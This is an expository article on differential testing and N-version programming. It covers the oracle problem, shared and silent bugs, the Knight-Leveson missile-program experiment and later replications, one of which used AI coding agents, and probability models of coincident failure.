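# Bugs shared across implementations in differential testing of compilers and protocols

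## What is differential testing, and which bugs can it not see?

Differential testing is a way of finding bugs in software by running the same input through several programs that claim to do the same job and looking for outputs that differ. It suits software that many groups have written separately from one published document, called the *specification*. Each program that claims to follow the specification is an *implementation*, and a case where implementations give different outputs for the same input is a *discrepancy*. C compilers are the usual example. They translate source code into instructions a machine can run, and the C standard fixes what the translated program must do. Another example is libraries for TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. A document called RFC 5280 sets the rules by which they decide whether to trust the certificates a website presents.

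Differential testing finds many real bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen et al., 2011) reports more than 325 found with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. The method relies on separately written programs going wrong in different ways. If they all go wrong in the same way, their outputs agree and the tester has no reason to look for a bug.

### The oracle problem

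A test needs an input and some way of telling whether the output is right. A generator can write millions of random C programs without human help, but somebody still has to work out what each one should print. For a random program, the only way to do that is to follow the same steps as the computer. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, called this the ugliest problem in testing.

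Testers call any source of the correct answer an *oracle*, and the lack of an easily obtained one is the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects what a program did. They compare it with an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict but is unavailable except in trivial cases. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct.

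Some partial oracles take no work to build. A crash is never the right answer, so a tester can report every crash without knowing what the program should have printed. A regression test compares a program's current output with its earlier output, so it detects changes but misses errors that were already in the earlier output. The hardest programs to test are those written to find an answer nobody knows. Davis and Weyuker called these programs "non-testable" and proposed having someone else write the program again and comparing the two versions' outputs.

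### Comparison in place of an oracle

Engineers of safety-critical systems adopted differential testing early. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, a report to NASA, described several cases of it under the name "comparison testing". In one project, testers compared two versions of a nuclear reactor protection system, one from Babcock and Wilcox and one from the University of California at Berkeley, and assumed that any result on which they agreed was correct. On another reactor project, Gmeiner and Voges ran the comparison after all other checks and still found 18 errors, about 14% of all those the project detected.

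These teams differed in how much they trusted agreement between versions. The developers of the Airbus A310's slat and flap software did not test individual modules, because they considered each version the most stringent test of the other. The designers of Sperry's automatic landing system worried about faults common to their two versions and used other checks besides comparison.

The name "differential testing" comes from McKeeman, who described how the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers. A generator writes a random C program, several compilers translate it, and the translated programs run. If the compiler under test crashes or loops forever, a script files the program as a candidate bug. If every run finishes, the script files a discrepancy when the outputs differ and discards the program when they match. Another script then shortens each filed program by removing pieces such as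 a statement or a pair of braces, checking each time that the symptom still occurs, until 500 or 600 lines have shrunk to a few. An engineer looks at the program only after this reduction. This saves engineers' time but uses more machine time, since reducing a single program could take 10,000 compilations or more.

A discrepancy is not always a bug. The C standard places no requirement on some program behaviour, which it calls undefined, so two compilers can handle it differently without either being at fault. *CSMITHEDGE*, by Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, gives the example of a function that prints a message if x\*x is less than zero. When x is one million, the square is too large for a 32-bit integer. With optimisations off, GCC 7.5.0 (a widely used C compiler) produces a program in which the square wraps round to a negative number and the message is printed. At a higher optimisation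 level, GCC treats the square as never negative and deletes the check, so the program prints nothing. Both results are acceptable because this kind of overflow is undefined in C.

N-version programming uses the same comparison after release. Several teams each build a version of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter passes on the majority output. Knight and Leveson explain the appeal in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. If versions fail independently, the failure probability of the whole system falls roughly as the Nth power of a single version's. Their own experiment, however, found far more joint failures than independence predicts. With only two versions there is no majority, but a disagreement still shows that something is wrong. The A310's slat and flap control disconnects when its two programs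 diverge by more than a set threshold, and railway signals around Gothenburg turn red when their two programs disagree.

Barr and colleagues describe both testing and voting with a single rule, which runs *k* implementations on one input, finds the most common output, and accepts if that output occurs at least *t* times. For three implementations, *t* = 3 requires unanimity, as in differential testing, and *t* = 2 gives the majority vote. Measured against the ground truth, unanimity is incomplete wherever the specification permits more than one output, as with the overflowing square. A careful generator can avoid this by producing only programs with a single permitted meaning. Unanimity is also unsound, because all *k* implementations can give the same wrong output. The generator cannot fix this, because the tester gets no signal on the inputs that trigger it.

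### Three compilers and one expression

One of the bugs on McKeeman's list involves the expression `(++n,0) ? --n : 1`. Under the C standard, a program that sets n to 5, evaluates this expression and prints n should print 6. The program first carries out `++n`, which makes n equal to 6, and then takes 0 as the value of the parentheses. Zero counts as false, so the program selects the 1 after the colon and never carries out `--n`. A compiler tested at DIGITAL dropped the `++`, which would make this program print 5. Another compiler could have a different defect that increments n twice, making the program print 7. Three compilers, A, B and C, can then produce the following results.

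| Case | A | B | C | What the tester sees | Which compiler a majority vote blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 | Agreement; the script discards the test | None |
| One wrong | 6 | 6 | 5 | A two-to-one split | C, which is wrong |
| Two wrong, same output | 6 | 5 | 5 | A two-to-one split | A, which is right |
| Two wrong, different outputs | 6 | 5 | 7 | A three-way split | None, for lack of a majority |
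| All wrong, same output | 5 | 5 | 5 | Agreement; the script discards the test | None |

Five situations produce only three kinds of evidence. The tester cannot tell 6-6-5 from 6-5-5 from the split alone, because both are two-to-one splits, and cannot tell 6-6-6 from 5-5-5 at all, because all three results agree in each case.

If A correctly prints 6 while B and C print 5, the bug report goes to A's developers. McKeeman imagined ranking compilers by failed tests per million, taking the majority answer as correct. The losers could either fix their bugs or "prove the majority wrong". Yang and colleagues checked each failing program by hand before reporting it, and expected this to catch a wrong majority. That is a reasonable hope for compilers, because the reduced program is a few lines long and the person checking can consult the standard. It is weaker if that person misreads the standard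 in the same way as the developers of B and C. A's developers might also change their compiler to match the others. Then all three would print 5, and there would be no discrepancy to expose the bug.

At run time nobody checks by hand. An N-version system that gets 6-5-5 acts on 5.

When the outputs are 5-5-5, there is no report to check, and the program is grouped with the millions on which nothing was wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this as "an inherent limitation of differential testing without an oracle".

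All three compilers can also be wrong without agreeing. If A and B wrongly print 5 and C wrongly prints 7, the tester correctly blames C but misses the bugs in A and B. If all three print different wrong numbers, the tester knows something is wrong but has to check the standard to find out what.

### Coincident failures, shared bugs and silent shared bugs

A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more implementations fail on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differ. The results 6-5-5, 6-5-7 and 5-5-5 are all examples. A *shared bug* is a mistake that makes two or more implementations give the same wrong output on the same input, so 6-5-7 is not an example. A *silent shared bug* is a shared bug present in every implementation under comparison. Of the five results, only 5-5-5 is an example.

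Knight and Leveson defined the failures they feared as identical incorrect outputs, but their main count includes every input on which more than one program failed. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents and counts failures the same way. In both studies, each program returns 241 true-or-false values per test, so two programs can fail the same test and still return different outputs. The count of coincident failures is therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs that triggered a shared bug.

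Some software gives essentially a yes-or-no answer, such as a TLS library checking a certificate. If two of these libraries are both wrong about a certificate, they must give the same wrong answer, even if their bugs are unrelated, so comparing the two does not reveal the error. The same holds for frankencerts, artificial certificates that researchers splice together from parts of real ones to compare such libraries.

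Whether a shared bug is silent depends on which compilers are compared. If the tester compares only two compilers, every bug they share is silent. Adding a third compiler without the bug produces a discrepancy, but the majority vote favours the wrong result, and it takes three correct compilers to outvote the two. Testers also often compare one compiler with itself at several optimisation levels, a practice that Even-Mendoza and colleagues describe alongside the comparison of different compilers. A mistake in the code that reads the source text is then silent, because that code runs at every level.

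Differential testing can also miss a fault on only some inputs, because two implementations may give the same wrong output on some inputs and differ on others. Knight calculated how many more tests this can require. Suppose a fault in one of two versions causes failure on a random input with probability *p*, and the other version gives the same wrong output on a share *r* of those failing inputs. With a true oracle, the tester needs 1/*p* random tests on average to expose the fault. Comparison alone exposes it only when the outputs differ, which in the worst case raises the average to 1/((1 − *r*)*p*). This is twice as many tests at *r* = 0.5 and fifty times as many at *r* = 0.98, while at *r* = 1 comparison never exposes the fault.

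The worst case assumes that the matching fault in the other version never shows up separately. If it does, and causes failures as often as the first, the tester may find and fix it. Nothing then masks the original fault, and the average number of tests needed to find it becomes (2 − *r*)/(2(1 − *r*)*p*), which is 1.5 times the oracle's figure at *r* = 0.5 and 25.5 times at *r* = 0.98. Knight concluded that comparison is almost as powerful as an oracle unless *r* is very close to one. That is fair as long as tests take almost no effort, which is nearly true of random C programs, but at *r* = 1 comparison can't find the fault however many tests are run.

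### Suspected causes, and the trouble with counting

Shared bugs have three suspected causes. Implementers may misread the same passage of the specification in the same way; Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures in their study to passages that were hard or ambiguous. Implementations may contain the same code, and therefore the same bugs, through copying or common ancestry. Developers may also rely on the same tests, so they remove the bugs those tests catch and leave the ones the tests miss.

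Shared bugs that produce no discrepancy are hard to count because they never appear in a discrepancy log. Knight and Leveson point to two earlier N-version experiments that treated an output as correct whenever both versions produced it, and so could have missed errors common to both. Saglietti and Ehrenberger estimated the reliability of systems that had been through comparison testing, assuming that two versions are less likely to fail identically than to disagree. Knight accepted that this holds when testing starts but not when it ends. Testers fix the faults that cause disagreements, so faults that cause identical failures make up a growing share of those that remain. Exhaustive comparison testing reduces the probability of disagreement to zero but can leave some probability of identical failure.

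Counting shared bugs therefore requires correct answers from outside the group of programs being compared. Knight and Leveson took theirs from a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They acknowledged that all 28 programs might share an undetected fault, but thought this very unlikely.

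## How often do separately written programs fail on the same input?

If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one input in a million. Knight and Leveson doubted that real programs fail independently. They thought that people solving a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work separately, and in the mid-1980s they ran a large experiment to test this.

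### Twenty-seven programs, one million tests

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The task originally came from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar reflections, given as points on a plane, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers by rules that come with the input. Each program returned the launch decision, which is the only real output, and 240 intermediate results that Knight and Leveson collected to help them detect errors.

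To keep the programs separate, the experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and answered questions only by email so that nobody would pick up a hint in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests differed for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, with the 28th program, called "gold", as the oracle. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such tests, each representing an unusual radar event, corresponded to about twenty years of use.

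Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of the tests. On average, a program failed about 700 tests in a million.

Program 3, from Virginia, failed on 2,297 of the million inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about two of the million inputs (0.002297 × 0.000936 × 1,000,000). They failed together on 325.

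Knight and Leveson made the same comparison for all 27 programs at once. Let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the programs' failure rates. Under independence, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The probability *P*₁ that exactly one program fails is the sum, over all programs, of *P*₀*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ). The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. With the published failure counts, this predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million tests, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* gives the same figure. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, almost ten times as many. Their *z* statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed and predicted counts, was 100.51, where any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

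The programs also failed together in larger groups than chance would explain. If their failures were independent, we would expect three or more programs to fail on the same input less than once in the million tests. Three or more failed on 704 inputs, and eight programs failed on two of those inputs.

Studying at the same university does not explain the shared failures, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson initially examined involved programs from both the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them.

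### What the programs got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some of the 45 were ordinary slips, such as writing `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, which made one program fail 1,297 times. The shared faults were generally more obscure.

The specification required the programs to compare two angles, but four programmers compared the angles' cosines instead. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs used a comparison function that treated nearly equal numbers as equal, and near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes as the angle changes. For example, the cosines of 0 and 0.1 degrees are both 1.00000 to five decimal places. This fault made each of the four programs fail in borderline cases, between 71 and 206 times each, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

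Another shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at one end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the two programs used the result differently. The first program also failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

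Programmers can make the same mistake without their programs failing together very often, and programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures in the 27 programs to the code and found both equivalent logical errors and apparently different ones that caused correlated failures. They concluded that some special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once. The next section describes the model behind this idea, in which each input has its own probability of making a program fail.

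Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults came from ambiguity, inconsistency or deficiency in the specification. An earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute had exposed ambiguities in it, and they had rewritten it before their own students started. They attributed the cosine fault to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault to an incomplete analysis of cases. They weren't neutral judges of a document they had prepared themselves, but both examples support them. Later writers have sometimes reported the result differently. For instance, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications among the causes that the 1986 experiment showed.

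Knight and Leveson offered two other explanations. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, and in a questionnaire the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had caused the most trouble. Alternatively, compilers and ordinary tests may catch one-off slips more easily, so that shared faults make up more of the faults that remain. Inexperience cannot fully explain the shared faults, because the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults in common with others.

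### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

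The critics said that UCLA's own experiments had produced different results. In one, teams wrote six programs in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of faults, whereas independence concerns failures, and UCLA had published no failure rates for those programs. They also noted that testing after acceptance found just five more faults, two of them identical. A NASA project with programs from four universities had confirmed that failures were not independent, and Kelly himself had helped analyse it.

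Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few and doubted the quality of the programs. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 tests only decided which programs could enter the experiment. The programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was also much lower than the 0.27 in Kelly's earlier study, although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. This is a fair defence of the individual programs, but it does not show whether more thorough testing would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cited Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

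Avizienis and Lyu also objected that the problem was too small. Its specification ran to six pages, compared with 64 in the UCLA project, and they thought the shorter specification left less room for programs to differ. Knight and Leveson argued that the longer one left less room because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. The UCLA team had itself concluded that part of its specification was overspecified.

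Joseph's objection about voting matters most for differential testing. Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever two of its programs failed. Joseph argued that it gives a wrong result only when the two fail in a similar way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is right for a missile launcher, which has to act, but Joseph's distinction is the right one for testing, because comparison misses only identical wrong outputs. The 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed are therefore an upper limit on the number it could miss.

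The reply gives a clue about how far below that limit the true number lies. At the critics' suggestion, Knight and Leveson retook the votes with a separate majority on each of the 241 values, and the results were identical. If two of three programs fail on the same input but get different values wrong, each value still has two correct votes and the system gives the right answer. Since separate voting changed nothing, programs that failed together must usually have gotten at least one of the same values wrong. A tester who compared all 241 values might still have noticed differences in the other values.

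### Fewer joint failures in Hong Kong

A project in 2002 came closer to what the critics had asked for. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) describes how 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong each wrote a navigation program in C that estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. The NASA project had used the same task in 1985, with an early specification that contained errors, and recorded more than 21,000 coincident failures in 920,746 tests. The Hong Kong teams worked from a corrected version.

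Cai and colleagues ran the finished programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty of the programs never failed. The other four failed 618, 2,760, 2 and 1,351 times, with 57 coincident failures among them. No input caused more than two programs to fail.

Putting these four counts into the 1986 formula gives about 62 expected coincident failures if the programs fail independently. The observed count was 57, so overall these programs failed together about as often as expected by chance. Some individual pairs differed more from the expected count. Two programs with related faults in detecting failed sensors failed together 25 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. Another pair was expected to fail together about seventeen times but never did, because the two programs mostly failed under different sensor conditions.

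The teams had made many of the same mistakes earlier. During acceptance testing, Cai and colleagues found the same display error in 13 of the 34 programs, even though the specification stated the display algorithm clearly. Seven programs had a fatal initialisation problem. Four omitted a step that cuts sensor readings to 12 bits, which 11 of the NASA teams had also omitted. All 34 programs had to pass the same set of about 1,200 acceptance tests, so these faults were gone before the final count. Knight and Leveson had used a different test set for each program to avoid this filtering. The Hong Kong result therefore suggests that a good common test suite can remove many shared faults, contrary to what Shimeall and Leveson found. It is weak evidence that the programmers made independent mistakes. Cai and colleagues also credit the stable specification and better training, and their project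 cannot separate these influences.

They overestimate the benefit of voting. They divide the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three programs and conclude that a majority vote fails about 15,000 times less often than a single program. But each pair of programs belongs to 32 different groups of three, so they should have divided 57 × 32, or 1,824, which gives an improvement of about 460 times. That is still a very large gain, and it is possible because so few programs failed on the same inputs.

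### The same problem, given to coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools to write, run and correct programs. They used five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked each combination for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 configurations. Every agent received the original specification, fifteen worked examples and the comparison function, but no suggested algorithm. Twelve configurations produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer on at least one of the 200 acceptance tests. The remaining 48 entered the main experiment.

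Of these 48 programs, 21 failed at least once in a million tests. Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 27 programs in the 1986 experiment had failed, but the original table lists six with no failures, so the correct number is also 21. From the new programs' failure rates, Ron and colleagues calculated that there would be 115.36 coincident failures if the programs failed independently. They observed 429 (*z* = 29.20).

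Using different languages and different agents did surprisingly little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 had exactly the same failing inputs, and in most of those 121 the two programs came from different agent systems.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points and can be far larger. For example, the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) lie almost on a line. A circle of radius 1 encloses them, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 5.05. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius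 3.

In their abstract, Ron and colleagues attribute shared failures to "hard or ambiguous" passages, but their analysis supports "hard" much better than "ambiguous". Whether three points fit inside a circle has one correct answer, and they describe the shortcut of using the circumcircle as simply incorrect.

They do identify one real ambiguity. For two other conditions, a program may compare either the interior angle between two lines or the angle that completes the full turn. These choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers with the limited-precision comparison function. This problem closely resembles the cosine fault of 1986, which Knight and Leveson blamed on the programmers. It can explain very few of the coincident failures, because the Rust programs alone account for 419 of the 429 and failed only on the two circle conditions.

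### What a vote does with a shared fault

Ron and colleagues do not list each program's failures, but their published figures nearly determine them. The Python, Rust and Pascal programs, taken separately, each have 419 coincident failures. All 48 programs together have only 429, so nearly all of the 419 must be the same inputs in every language. The 121 exact matches could come from a group of 16 programs with identical failures, which contains 120 pairs, plus one separate pair. The figures fit if two further programs failed on the same 419 inputs and on others of their own, in which case 18 of the 48 programs have the circumcircle fault.

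This is an inference, but the programs Ron and colleagues have published could confirm it. Shape of Code gives counts of 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust, without explaining the difference.

If all 18 programs also give the same wrong output on these 419 inputs, the 17,296 possible groups of three programs from the 48 divide as follows.

| Programs with the fault | Groups of three | What a tester sees | Majority output |
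|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,060 | Agreement | Right |
| One | 7,830 | A two-to-one split | Right |
| Two | 4,590 | A two-to-one split | Wrong |
| Three | 816 | Agreement | Wrong |

The majority is wrong in 5,406 groups, or 31%, but comparison misses the bug in only 816, just under 5%. Comparison is therefore much more reliable for detecting this bug than voting is for tolerating it. Comparing only two programs is less reliable and would miss the bug about 14% of the time, because both programs are faulty in 153 of the 1,128 possible pairs.

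Ron and colleagues do not report whether the wrong outputs were identical. Many probably were, because each condition has only one possible wrong value and fixed rules determine the rest of the output from the fifteen conditions. The two programs with additional failures may have had other faults that changed some of their outputs. If any of the wrong outputs differed, there would be fewer than 816 silent cases.

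Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful, because the average number of failures falls from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. They count a group as failing whenever two of its programs fail, and 11,844 groups never fail. The inferred set of 18 faulty programs reproduces both figures.

A single program failed 387 times on average. About 157 of those failures came from the 419 shared inputs, and voting among three programs reduced that number only to about 131. The other 230 came mostly from one very poor program that failed 10,469 times, and voting removed almost all of them. A vote among three therefore protects very well against one bad program but very little against a fault that more than a third of the programs have.

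The published counts from all three experiments allow the same calculation. The table below gives the average number of failures per million tests for a single program, for a majority of three, and for a majority of three if failures were independent.

| Experiment | Single program | Majority of three | Majority of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 702 | 37 | 1.1 |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,391 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
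| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

The coding agents wrote the most reliable programs on average but gained the least from voting. Their coincident failures were 3.7 times the number expected by chance, compared with almost ten times in 1986, but this ratio counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or eighteen. In 1986, most coincident failures involved two to four of the 27 programs, so a random group of three would seldom contain two that failed together. When 18 of 48 programs fail together, a random group of three often contains at least two of them. An engineer who assumed independent failures would have underestimated the number of failures from a group of three by a factor of about 34 in 1986 and more than 400 in 2026.

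These majority figures, like the counts of coincident failures, are upper limits on the effect of shared bugs. They also come from two small programming problems. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and Csmith's comparisons of C compilers found no shared wrong answers.

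## Why do programs fail together when their authors never met?

Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, built a probability model of this effect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. In the model, the programmers share no code or hints, but their programs still fail together more often than they would if the failures were independent.

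### The difficulty function

People are more likely to write some programs than others for a given specification, and developing a new version amounts to drawing one at random from all the programs they might write. The probability that a program drawn this way fails on the input *x* is θ(*x*). *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calls θ the *difficulty function*, a clearer name than Eckhardt and Lee's "intensity of coincident errors". *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of flight control software, for which θ would probably be higher during a landing in severe wind shear than in level flight through calm air.

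A finished program either always fails on an input *x* or never does. The probability of failure on *x*, written θ(*x*), reflects only uncertainty about which program the developers will write. The next input is also uncertain, so the probability that a single version fails is E[θ], the average of θ(*x*) over the inputs that occur in use or in testing.

Now suppose that two teams each write a version. On a fixed input *x* the two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

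P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term, E[θ]², is the answer an engineer would get by assuming independence. The variance is never negative, so the true figure is at least as high. The two are equal only if θ is the same for every input that can occur, meaning all those inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

They compared the situation to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under the first condition and 60% under the second. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, and neither influences the other. But because the same condition affects both coins, they both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from independent coins.

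The effect is much larger in software, where most inputs cause no failures. Suppose θ is 0.3 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. One version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.003² = 0.000009, but the model gives 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009, a hundred times more. If the first version fails, the input must be among that 1%, so the probability that the second also fails rises from 0.003 to 0.3.

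The factor of 100 depends only on how rare the hard inputs are. If a share *q* of inputs has difficulty *t* and the rest have none, the joint failure probability is *qt*², compared with *q*²*t*² under independence, so the ratio is 1/*q*. Better programmers might reduce *t* from 0.3 to 0.03. Joint failures would then fall from 900 per million inputs to 9, but that is still 100 times what independence predicts, so programs that rarely fail do not necessarily fail independently.

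In the extreme case, θ is either 0 or 1 on every input, so all versions fail on exactly the same inputs. Littlewood points out that a second version then brings no benefit.

### What makes an input hard

The model includes only whether programs fail, not why, so θ can be high even when programmers made different mistakes. It therefore also covers the cases Brilliant and colleagues found, in which different logical errors caused failures on the same special inputs.

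*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes how unrelated faults can make programs fail together. In NASA's navigation project, one module had to decide which sensors had failed. Two dissimilar faults in this module led to many coincident failures, probably because both tended to show when a sensor's status changed.

Programs can also fail together for a reason that has little to do with what programmers find difficult. In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple nuclear reactor protection system. In a follow-up, researchers switched individual faults on and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Several pairs of apparently unrelated faults did so more often than they would have if the failures were independent, and by almost the same factor.

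The failures coincided because one output was true if any of several internal conditions was true. If a program gets one of these conditions wrong, the mistake affects the output only when all the other conditions are false. If that happens on 1% of inputs, two unrelated faults can affect the output only on the same 1%, so they cause joint failures about a hundred times as often as independence predicts, the same 1/*q* factor as before. Bishop calls this *error masking*.

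The missile problem from the 1986 experiment contains many such "any of these" tests, and Bishop suggests it could be close to a worst case. He estimates that masking there could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred. Knight and Leveson observed an almost tenfold excess, so masking might account for a good part of it, although Bishop's estimate does not show how much.

### Adding more versions

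The probability that *N* separately written versions all fail is E[θ^*N*], where θ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Each additional version removes 70% of the remaining joint failures on inputs where θ is 0.3, but none on inputs where θ is 1. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, mention one way θ could be 1. If a project manager sends every team the same wrong instruction, every program fails on the inputs it affects.

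The next table extends the example and gives the expected number of inputs on which all versions fail. Of a million inputs, 10,000 have θ = 0.3, another 100 have θ = 1, and the rest have θ = 0.

| Versions | From inputs with θ = 0.3 | From inputs with θ = 1 | Total | Total if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 100 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 0.03 |
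| 5 | 24 | 100 | 124 | 0.0000003 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 100 | 100 | practically 0 |

Inputs on which every version fails account for about 3% of a single version's failures. With ten versions, they account for nearly all the joint failures that remain, so a tester who already compares ten compilers would gain almost nothing from an eleventh written in the same way.

Majority voting is more sensitive to difficult inputs, because a vote fails when most versions are wrong, even if some are right. If θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.3, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, not much better than a single version. If θ is 0.6, that probability is 0.648, and adding versions pushes it towards 1. In the 2026 experiment with coding agents, the inferred 18 faulty programs out of 48 would put θ at about 0.375 on the inputs they failed. This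 is below one half, so a large enough vote would usually have given the right answer.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how well voting would work under several distributions of θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. In one, a single version fails on an average of two in 10,000 inputs and θ never exceeds 0.1. If versions failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but under this distribution it takes seventeen. In another, seven versions are better than five or nine. They invented these distributions for illustration because they had no data on the real one.

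### Two development methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model gives every team the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for teams that must work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Programs written by method A have the difficulty function θ_A, and programs written by method B have θ_B. On a fixed input, one program of each kind fails with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*), and the average over inputs is

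P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the two methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals that function's variance, as in the earlier model. But the covariance can also be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose two methods, A and B, each have θ = 0.3 on 1% of inputs and zero elsewhere. If the same inputs are hard for both, there are 900 joint failures per million inputs. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, there are 450, and if 10% are, there are 90. Independence would give 9, which corresponds to an overlap of only 1%. For the covariance to be negative, B's programs must fail less often on A's hard inputs than on inputs in general. That is hard to achieve, but an overlap of 10% already cuts joint failures to a tenth of those at full overlap, even though the covariance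 is still positive.

Using a different method for the second version can also make things worse. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a mixed pair can be worse than using method A for both versions if method B produces much less reliable programs. A mixed pair is still at least as good as the average of a pure A pair and a pure B pair. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] cannot exceed the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²].

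A tester who wants to avoid inputs on which every version fails should spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods. With five versions and three equally good methods (A, B and C), Littlewood and Miller's result implies that AABBC is better than AAABC. They found no equally simple rule for majority votes among three versions, and Littlewood and colleagues note that three different methods can do worse than one in that case.

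For the covariance to be negative in practice, the second method would have to be especially good at the inputs that the first handles badly. For instance, one team might calculate with exact fractions and the other with rounded decimals. Nearly equal numbers would cause trouble for the rounded version, while very long calculations might exhaust the exact version's memory. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that developers know enough to choose methods this way. Developers may know which mistakes a method encourages, but they seldom know how often those mistakes will cause failures.

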